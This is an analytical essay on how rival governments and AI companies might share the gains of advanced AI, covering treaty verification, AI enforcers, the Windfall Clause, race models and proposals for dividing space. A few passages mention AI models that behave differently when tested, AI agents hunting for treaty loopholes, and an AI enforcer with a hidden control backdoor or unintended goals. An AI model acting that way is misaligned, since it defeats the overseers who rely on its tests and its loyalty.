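AI agents can already do some of the legal work. AI-written arguments submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, although the judges found the legal analysis weak. In another test, AI models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but did not follow that method. A capable agent might also look for loopholes, for instance by reasoning that it is not bound by a treaty it never signed. Governments could close that loophole by naming their AI agents in the treaty.

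#### Who checks the checker

Before relying on such a system, a rival would need to know that it will behave as promised, that the inspected version is the one in control, and that the owner can't replace it or secretly build an obedient one elsewhere. Testing can't prove that the system will behave as promised, because some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Inspecting the code doesn't prove that the same code is in control, or that the owner can't replace it or build another system.

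Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using AI to inspect AI facilities. An AI verifier could examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility complied, without revealing any secrets. But both governments would have to trust the verifier, the chips it runs on and whoever installed it. Each government could bring its own verifier, so that a cheat would have to deceive both, but each would then worry that the other's verifier was being used to spy.

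Some promises are easier to check because their results are visible. If AI agents must deliver a fixed quantity of resources every month, the recipient will notice a missed delivery. A rival would find it much harder to notice that agents inside a government laboratory had started forbidden research. Automatic payments may therefore be a practical early use of these systems, although the payer could still become strong enough to end the payments.

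Reliable systems of this kind may not exist before one side pulls ahead. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that START followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, and that it mostly required counting weapons both sides already understood. AI that can reliably inspect other AI may arrive only when AI is also accelerating its own development, and one side could suddenly take a decisive lead at that point. The powers could sign earlier, rely at first on human inspectors and chip counts, and add AI enforcement once both have tested it. But if the new systems came too late, the loser could rely only on the winner's promise.

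### A jointly built enforcer

The powers could build a shared military force strong enough to punish either of them, instead of binding themselves separately. Forethought imagines AI systems controlling the force and using it only to uphold the agreement and keep order. A human world police force would be dangerous because whoever captured it could rule everyone. Forethought hopes a jointly designed AI could be hard to tamper with and easy for both sides to check.

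The force could be smaller than the two economies. If each power had an economy of 5,000 units and devoted a tenth of it to its armed forces, a force with somewhat more than 500 units could deter either one. But a power that secretly converted the rest of its economy to weapons could overwhelm that force. The enforcer would therefore need excellent information, permission to act early, and the ability to grow along with the powers it policed.

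The powers would also have to decide who can order the enforcement force to act. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification technology for enforcement, to prevent abuse. But if there are only two parties, this rule lets the violator veto its own punishment. If either party could act alone, it could use the force to attack the other. Giving other countries some of the votes would help and also give them a say in an agreement that affects them.

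A mistake in building the AI enforcer could be worse than a broken treaty. If one side hid a way to take control of it, that side would gain a decisive strategic advantage that its rival had helped fund. If the AI pursued goals that neither side intended, both would face an opponent they had designed to be stronger than themselves. The powers would need to solve much of the problem of controlling advanced AI before they could safely use it to enforce an agreement to share its benefits.

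### Gradual merging

The powers could also become so dependent on each other that a break would badly hurt both. Forethought suggests that they merge functions they now duplicate, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies. The Europeans began in the 1950s with coal and steel, which countries needed to make weapons, and one explicit aim was to make conflict less thinkable. The closest equivalent today might be the United States and China making advanced chips together, each producing parts the other could not quickly replace.

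Merging does not require a perfect inspection system or an incorruptible enforcer, but it takes a long time. European governments began sharing control of coal and steel in 1952 and did not introduce the euro until 1999. They were also mostly allies, and American troops protected many of them. Rivals may be unwilling to depend on each other for the technology they most fear losing.

Advanced AI could also undo the dependence. A power with enough robots and automated research might learn to make the other side's parts within months, and it could prepare in secret before leaving. Shared factories would protect the weaker side only until the stronger side could replace them. Until then, they would make a sudden break more damaging and give each side's engineers a close view of what the other was building.

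## Proposals for companies to share the winnings

A court can make a company keep a promise to share its profits as long as the company is weaker than the state. The best-known proposal that relies on this is the *Windfall Clause*, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The company signs it before it has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

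### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) made the proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. They define a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of more than about 1% of world economic output, and they found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco's were above 0.1%.

The promised payments rise in brackets, as income tax does:

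| Annual profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Even a company whose profits equalled world output would owe only 47% of them.

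O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration. Because each rate applies only within its bracket, a company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments below 1% of world output also have a legal purpose, since a company that has been paying would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The company signs the contract with a *distributor*, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. If the company does not pay, the distributor can sue.

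American company directors must act in the interest of the company, so they need a business reason to give money away. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise is cheap because a windfall is so unlikely. If the $5 trillion year had a one in a thousand chance of happening, the promise would cost $488 million on average. In return, the company could gain goodwill from customers, attract researchers who want a responsible employer, and give governments less reason to tax it heavily or seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

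This argument weakens as AI improves. If the chance of the $5 trillion year rose to 10%, the promise would cost about $49 billion on average, and shareholders could reasonably ask whether goodwill is worth that much. A company is therefore most likely to sign while it still seems far from a windfall.

However, the clause does not insure rivals against losing, because the money goes to the public and the owners of a losing company get no more of it than anyone else. Fear of losing therefore gives them little reason to sign. Unlike Bostrom's common good principle, the clause fixes how much the winner must pay, but the winner keeps most of its profits and full control of its AI systems and data centres. If it used them to escape the courts, the distributor could do nothing.

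### What companies have promised so far

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI made a comparable arrangement in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled it. The company dropped the caps in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social good as well as profit. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

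In October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values this stake at about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value. If each rise is measured from the previous one, the fund could hold 15% after a tenfold increase in the company's value. The fund's share would then grow with the company's success, much as under a Windfall Clause, but the additions are optional.

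The fund also gives outsiders a much weaker claim than a Windfall Clause would. A distributor under the clause is independent of the company, whereas Anthropic wholly owns its fund. Because the fund is a limited liability company, it does not have to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, as American foundations must, and it can disclose less. But it could pay individuals directly, which a charity could not. Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund or when payments will begin. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more a statement of future intention than a present action.

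Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. The company's filing for that offering describes the pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Canelakes also reports an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with up to three shares for each one pledged.

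Other plans are less definite. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, promised to give every child in America one SpaceX share in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

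The value of promised shares also depends on which company wins the race. Anthropic's fund will be worth a great deal if Anthropic wins and perhaps very little if another company does. To benefit no matter who wins, the public would need similar promises from every leading company.

### Whether sharing the prize slows a race

How much sharing the prize reduces the pressure to hurry depends on who receives the shared part and how much the losing companies value it.

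#### Giving the prize to good causes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies that each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the company's AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a company down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest company wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The number e measures how much a company dislikes losing, from 0 if a rival's victory is as good for the company as its own to 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

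Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is greater by Δ. The second company can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level that is lower by Δ. It gains from this if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which its rival has nothing to gain:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5, it chooses a safety of only 40%.

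Now suppose every company promises to give a fraction τ of its winnings to good causes. Let d measure how much the companies dislike this use of the money, again from 0 for as good as keeping it to 1 for as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety becomes

s = Δ × (1 − τd) / (e × (1 − τ)), up to a maximum of 1

If d is 0.2 and the companies promise half of their winnings, the leader's safety rises from 40% to 72%. If they promise about 65%, it reaches 100%. If a safe victory without sharing is worth 1, the leader's expected value also rises, from 0.40 without a clause to 0.65 with the smaller promise and 0.87 with the larger one.

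Companies that do not yet know who will lead may go further and promise all their winnings. They gain by doing so if d is below 1 minus the value of racing. With two companies, an e of 0.5 and capabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 2, racing carries a 23% risk of disaster and is worth about 0.58 to each, so both would sign if d were below about 0.4. With five companies, the risk is 45% and the limit for d rises to about 0.67. A company might then sign even if it would rather see a rival win than give its own winnings to these causes.

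Bova and colleagues also find that companies can often agree more easily once they know who is ahead. Companies in their model gain mainly by avoiding a disaster, which the leader still fears. They gain nothing from certainty itself, because the model assumes they value each extra unit of winnings equally. The finding therefore conflicts less with the case for signing early than it seems to.

Bova and colleagues conclude that a clause agreed early is credible, since companies would rarely want to return to a race without one. This applies only before anyone has won. In the example with the larger promise, a company that won safely would have 1 if it kept everything and 0.87 if it paid. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They also propose that the clause bind a company only if all its competitors have signed, so one refusal could prevent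 the whole agreement.

#### Giving part of the prize to the loser

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser itself receives the share. Two players with linear value decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, q the chance that it is safe, D what each player loses in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share that goes to whoever comes second. The players then expect

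first to deploy: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: SqV − (1 − q)D

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D. The size of that loss therefore has no effect on whether a player would rather be first. Being first is better as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)q)

But deploying AGI is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players there rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

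Suppose deploying AGI lowers a player's payoff by 10, a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 100, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the winner shares nothing. If V, the value of safe AGI, is 60, deploying is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. Letting the rival deploy is worth −50, so each player tries to deploy first. Both would be better off if neither deployed.

The suicide region disappears if the second player's share is at least

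(1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

In the example, the required share is 50/110, or about 45%, and it approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. A smaller share helps but may not be enough. With a 40% share, the players would no longer rush to deploy an AGI worth 60, but they would still rush to deploy one worth between 100 and 200.

The paper suggests sharing the prize through a Windfall Clause, but in this model a donation to the public does far less than a payment to the rival. If the winner gives 45% to the public and the rival gets no benefit from it, being first is better once V exceeds about 37. If the 45% goes to the rival instead, being first is better only once V reaches about 220, which is also where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. Bova and colleagues find a stronger effect from donations because the losing companies in their model also value the donated money.

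In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that prize-sharing needs an authority that can force the winner to pay, and that no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary body that would arrange cooperation between AI developers, charge them a fee and spend it on safety research. The cooperation would speed up development, so the fee would have to cover the added danger. The scheme could also backfire if the research it funded made AI more capable.

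#### What one company achieves alone

Gan's model of three racing companies, which is separate from the model of pauses between countries, shows how much a company gains from speed. Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, means a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

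N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by about 2.5. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, here one half. Each of the three companies would therefore accept a month of delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083, which would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. Under a rule chosen for their joint benefit, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

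In the main scenario, the winner gets two thirds of the industry's value and the other two companies get a sixth each. The table shows how the risk of catastrophe changes if the companies share more evenly or slow down.

| What the companies do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, with two thirds for the winner | 75% |
| Race, with half for the winner and a quarter for each of the others | 49% |
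| Race, with a third for each | 12% |
| All follow the common speed rule | 6% |
| One follows the rule, the others race | 57% |

Moving a sixth of the total value from the winner to the losers thus removes more than a third of the risk. If the winner instead gave half its prize to the public, the reduction in cumulative hazard that each company requires would fall only from 0.083 to about 0.058, and the risk of catastrophe would stay above 53%. All these figures depend on κ, which Gan chose so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable.

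When one company follows the speed rule alone, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for this research only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three companies followed the rule. The careful company would also give up its chance of the prize for a modest gain in safety. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its own safety promise to pause development, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

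Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They committed to internal safety controls and external audits, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to lower the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

### Direct deals between rivals

Companies could share the prize by exchanging shares before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two companies have even odds of winning 100 units, and the loser gets nothing. Each gives a fifth of its shares to the owners of the other. A founder who owned all of one company and none of the other will now receive either 80 units or 20. If the founder's utility is the square root of the amount received, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 45 units, compared with 25 before the exchange and 50 under an even split. Investors who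 already own equal parts of both companies gain nothing.

A fifth gives founders substantial insurance, but much less than the 45% needed to close the suicide region in the earlier example. The protection also depends on the winner treating its minority shareholders fairly. The winner could issue new shares to its friends, stop paying dividends, or move its best AI into another company. Courts can usually prevent this if the winner still obeys them.

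One-sided ownership already exists among AI companies. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while developing rival models, so it would benefit if Anthropic won. The investment would give Anthropic's other owners no similar benefit if Google won.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised a different kind of help. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. This would end the most dangerous part of a race, but the charter does not specify what OpenAI would receive in return, and it lets OpenAI judge whether a rival qualifies.

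The charter was still on OpenAI's website in October 2025, when Lévesque consulted it for *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). OpenAI is not known to have acted on the promise. At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic's best model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index, and the two companies were still competing. A small lead on an index does not show that Anthropic is close to AGI, so OpenAI has not clearly broken its promise. But the promise may become harder to keep after OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public in 2027, because new shareholders could object to helping a competitor win.

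### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and sharing profits can count as a restraint. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had set prices together and pooled their profits, partly because pooling gave them less reason to compete. Congress passed an exemption for some struggling newspapers the following year. An agreement to share the prize for AGI would likewise give companies less reason to compete. This is its main benefit, because it would make the race safer, but it is also the main ground for challenging the agreement in court.

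A company that signs a Windfall Clause by itself avoids this problem because it makes no agreement with its rivals. The version that Bova and colleagues recommend would be more exposed to it because that version takes effect only if all competitors sign.

Even talk of a joint slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind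 publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, though by Gan's estimate that would bring only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, but a signed contract to share profits would be much easier to prove.

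Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the essay, asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He also sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

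Antitrust law already treats some cooperation more leniently. Gan points out that, according to Justice Department guidance, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could reasonably treat rules about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though the model does not show that an exemption would be harmless. A profit-sharing agreement fits neither category well, because it sets no prices but reduces the reward for offering a better product.

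Guidance might therefore be enough for companies to discuss safety tests, but a binding agreement to share the winnings would probably need a new law. Such a law would not protect the companies from competition authorities in other countries, and it could not bring their Chinese rivals into the agreement.

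## Proposals for governments to share the future

Only governments could bind American and Chinese developers to the same terms. Proposals for governments differ widely in what they would share. A joint laboratory would share the AI itself, while a coalition led by one country would share some of the income and services that AI produces. The most ambitious plan would slow AI development in the United States and China for about a decade, then divide the stars.

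### Building the best AI together

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) contrasts AI with missiles. When the United States and Russia agreed to limit their missile launchers, each could spend the savings on something more useful. Giving up advanced AI would also mean losing the medicines, inventions and economic growth it could bring. But AI models are software and cost almost nothing to copy, so the follower would never be behind if the leader always handed over its best model.

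Because the country in the lead could secretly keep its best model, Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to build the models together. They would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that might be called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adjust it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split *inference compute* (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally, because having the same model would matter little if one country could run 10,000 times as many copies.

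The equal split of computing power may be the hardest term to accept. If the United States had five times as much as China, as in *AI 2027*, it would have to hand over 40% of its chips or stop building until China caught up.

The laboratory has a great advantage over a promise to share later because both countries receive each model as soon as it is ready, so a winner never has to give anything back. If the laboratory broke up, each country would keep a copy of each model and the race would resume from a fairly level start.

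That is a better prospect for the follower than for the leader. In the two-power example, a government with a 20% chance of winning would gain even if the laboratory later collapsed, because it would return to the race with even odds. An 80% favourite would lose its lead. By the earlier rule for how much trust an agreement needs, the favourite should join only if its confidence that the arrangement will last is above

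(3.2 − 2) / (3.70 − 2) = 71%

Goldstein and Salib describe sharing a model as "effectively free". Copying it is free, but giving up a lead isn't.

The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of everyone else, including any secret project that either government could start from the laboratory's latest discoveries. Having equal AI would not guarantee that the two countries stayed equally powerful. An example in Astral Codex Ten has the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they began at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years.

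### Paying other countries to cooperate

*Sharing the AI Windfall* is about what the United States could offer other countries while keeping its lead. It distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from *power-sharing*, which changes it. Disaster insurance and monitored access to an American model are examples of benefit-sharing, while giving other countries a say in how the United States uses its most advanced model is power-sharing. The two can overlap, since a very large payment that the giver can't take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

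Benefits could attract countries to a coalition for safe AI. Cullen O'Keefe, who helped develop the Windfall Clause, outlines one in his proposal "Chips for Peace". Its members, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In return, they would receive benefits that make up for the cost of regulation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* compares this kind of exchange to the Marshall Plan, under which American money helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gave the United States stronger allies and new customers.

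The United States could keep control of these benefits by offering models one to three generations behind its best, or models that only do a particular job, such as medical diagnosis. It could also provide access that it can monitor, slow down or switch off. These precautions protect the American lead, but they make the benefits poor insurance, because the recipient could lose them just when it was too weak to object.

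A bigger promise would not solve this. Suppose the United States asks China to stop racing in return for a share of future resources, and China will be left with 1 unit if the United States doesn't pay. If China has even odds of winning the race and values resources logarithmically, it should accept a promise of 1,000 units only if it is at least 67% confident of receiving them. It would need at least 50% confidence even if it were promised all 10,000 units.

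*Sharing the AI Windfall* also says that benefits alone might not persuade China to give up its most advanced projects. China might want real power in exchange, and if it expected to be left with nothing, it might attack American data centres pre-emptively. The essay suggests starting with small steps that either side can reverse. For instance, China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and the United States could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. But it acknowledges that such measures may fail once a country is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

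Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes a stronger guarantee for the countries that supply chips. They would keep selling chips to the United States in exchange for continued access to its best AI. They would also hold kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew that access. The threat is more believable than most, because by then the countries would already have lost the access they were trying to protect. However, the United States could secretly build data centres without the switches, and a country with a switch could use it for blackmail.

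### Slowing down until nobody can win

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It shows how the group's recommended policy, Plan A, might unfold. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. After that, all AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power. AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would have come in 2030 instead of 2040 if the two governments had not acted.

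Under the deal, both countries raise a common limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They also confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so that neither economy can suddenly outgrow the other. The deal applies Forethought's idea of growing in step to research, chips and factories together. It depends on inspections working for much longer than Gan's model suggests they would.

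Plan A tries to prevent anyone from winning the race, so it does not rely on a winner keeping a promise. The powers would divide space only at the end, when they should still be about equally strong. By then the agreement would no longer insure them against an unknown result, but neither could dictate terms to the other.

But if the deal collapses earlier, its parties return to the race with nothing settled about space. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan cites its modelling and puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040 at around 50%. If that happened, dividing space in 2029 would not help much unless the eventual winner felt bound by the division.

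Other countries would follow the same rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, though they would have little say in decisions. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a "nice gesture" that the plan doesn't strictly require. A gesture is a weak basis for a permanent share, but a data centre inside a country is at least harder to take away than access to a model run from abroad.

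#### Whether both powers would accept a tie

According to Astral Codex Ten, China has reason to agree because it shares American fears about AI moving too fast and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A tie is less attractive to the United States, which is ahead. An American government with an 80% chance of winning would still accept half of everything if it valued resources logarithmically. If it valued them by their square root, it would refuse, because racing would be worth 80.2 and half would be worth only 70.7, on a scale where everything is worth 100. It would then accept if racing carried at least a 12% risk of catastrophe that the deal removed.

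Mowshowitz discusses the objection that there may be no bargain both sides would accept. China might accept equality but not a deal that keeps it permanently second, while the United States might insist on staying first. If the rivals care more about their rank than about what they own, no division of resources can satisfy both. Mowshowitz agrees that finding acceptable terms would be difficult, but points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed. The pandemic also led governments to adopt measures that had seemed unthinkable months earlier. However, governments could end a lockdown at any time, and a lead given up to a rival would be much harder to recover.

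Plan A leaves AI companies in private hands. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a government worried enough to make such a deal would take over its AI companies instead. The two governments would then hold the power that Plan A tries to spread among dozens of developers.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it divides | Who gets a share | When the division applies |
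|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | AI models and the computing power to run them | The United States and China | As soon as each model is ready |
| Safety coalition | Money, services and limited access to AI | Countries that accept the safety rules | As long as the leader keeps providing them |
| Plan A on Earth | AI research, chips and economic growth | Mainly the two powers, with benefits for others | From 2029 in the scenario |
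| Plan A in space | Claims to stars and galaxies | Everyone | After superintelligence, with some space possibly held back |

### Who would own the galaxies

The plan's proposals for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team left them out of the main text because it worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off officials in Washington.

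In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to part of space and may sell it. A commenter on the forum version of *AI 2040* estimates that each person would get about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies if there are 20 billion. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, although it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers distributing only a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. One version of the plan sets aside a tenth for people who have behaved altruistically.

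The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide how the future is divided, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress improving their positions instead of cooperating to make it safe. Equal claims remove much of that incentive, since a stronger party does not receive more. But if people can sell their claims, some of the incentive returns, because others can use money made before the division to buy galaxies after it. A reward for altruism may not help much, because people could fake good behaviour to win it.

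Giving everyone an equal claim would also leave the two powers with much less than a deal between them would. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they would get about 400 of the 10,000 units in the two-power example. If each power is equally likely to win, that is still four times what the United States needs to prefer the deal to racing. If value grows with the logarithm of the units received, the United States would refuse the deal once its chance of winning rose above about 65%.

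Existing law does not provide for any of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and China have both joined, forbids countries to claim territory in space. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, the Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further, treating the Moon as the heritage of all mankind and calling for an international system to manage its resources and share them among all countries. Neither the United States nor China has joined it.

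A country that expects to reach the resources first has little reason to accept such terms. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in use. The United States might then be able to shut its rivals out of space, though they could respond by jamming satellites or attacking launch sites. But China might pull ahead in industry on Earth. If each country were likely to lead in one of these areas, the United States could offer China access to space in return for a share of what Chinese factories produce.

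#### Guarding property across millions of light-years

If colonists seized a galaxy that belonged to someone else, their neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent AI to stop its colony from taking what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. Each AI, or nightwatchman, would have to be stronger than anyone in its colony, and no probe could leave for another star without a copy. It would also stop colonists from causing vast suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe, but would otherwise leave them to govern themselves.

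Enforcement by nightwatchmen would make a share of space much more secure than a treaty could, but a mistake in their rules might last forever, and a flaw in a shared design could endanger every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one fails. Forethought's authors would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow list of rules.

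### Whether selling claims would make inequality permanent

The most basic objection to these claims is that they may turn out to be worthless. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who expect to exchange their OpenAI shares for galaxies fail to imagine how much superintelligence would change. In reply, a commenter accepts that nobody will own anything if AI pursues its own goals, but argues that AI might preserve property if it follows its developer's specification, as today's models mostly do. The commenter adds that developers have little reason to build an AI that redistributes everything.

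If property survives, tradable claims could make the inequality of one decade permanent. The poor would sell, the rich would buy, and nobody could earn enough through work to buy the claims back. Everyone might still be rich by present standards, but if energy limits how long people can live, the sellers would die much sooner than the buyers.

How serious this problem is depends on the price of a claim. If all reachable galaxies were worth as much as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion, a claim to two galaxies would cost about $50,000. Buying most of humanity's claims at that price would take most of the world's wealth. The commenter who estimated the size of each claim makes a similar point and doubts that many people could be persuaded to sell. But if half the world's people sold for $1,000 each, buyers would need only about $4 trillion, less than 1% of today's wealth.

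Russians sold their vouchers so cheaply partly because they were poor. Plan A deals well with this problem in the United States, where each person receives a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. An American with that income would not have to sell two galaxies to cover living expenses, but people in countries that depend on what the powers choose to share might.

One remedy is to forbid people to sell their claims, borrow against them or lease them for thousands of years. Laws already impose similar limits. Americans cannot sign away future Social Security payments, and most countries ban the sale of organs. But under such a ban, someone with no use for a distant galaxy could not trade it for something they wanted more. Forethought's 10% cap would permit some trade without letting anyone lose everything.

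Another remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. If people divided only the stars within 1,000 light-years of Earth, they would hold back roughly 99% of those within 10,000 light-years, because the Milky Way is a flat disc and the area within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. Later generations could then correct mistakes in the first division. But if later rounds gave each person an equal share, groups could gain by increasing their numbers. A country with a tenth of the world's people could make nine digital copies of each citizen and receive 53% of the next round. Counting all of someone's copies as one person would stop this, though people could still have many children and raise them to share their loyalties.

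Rival governments would also have a reason to compete for a stronger position before each round, as they would before any temporary treaty expired. Dividing space in stages therefore works better among citizens than between powers that might fight over what remains.

### Whether to guarantee a dictatorship its share

An agreement that protects China's share also protects whoever rules China. Rulers today grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them. A dictatorship with advanced AI might escape both limits and govern a large part of the universe for as long as the stars there last. Many people would find this unacceptable even if the dictatorship's subjects lived reasonably well.

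The danger extends beyond China. In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill warns that democracies could also become autocratic once governments no longer need people as workers or soldiers. A country that was democratic when it signed the agreement might be a dictatorship by the time it received its share.

Universal rules could prevent the worst abuses. Plan A bans slavery and torture everywhere, and the signatories could add a right to leave. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objects that such rules are far from sufficient and poorly defined. According to the supplement, even advanced AI may need considerable thought to settle exactly what the rules forbid. A rule against brainwashing would be even harder to define. The right to leave is easier to define, but a ruler could defeat it by keeping people ignorant of other places or denying them transport. Detecting this would require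 more surveillance than protecting property does.

A defender of the plan replies that tolerating other people's beliefs has worked better than fighting over them, as Europe learned from its religious wars. The defender also expects rigid beliefs to change over thousands of years. But another commenter points out that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that families might compete to show their loyalty by doing so. AI could then prevent the gradual change that has weakened dogmas in the past.

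The best reply is that without a deal, the same dictatorship might win everything. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship compete for 100 galaxies. Each galaxy produces 1 unit of value under the democracy and 0.2 under the dictatorship, and the value of the whole is simply the sum. At even odds, the average results are

race: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

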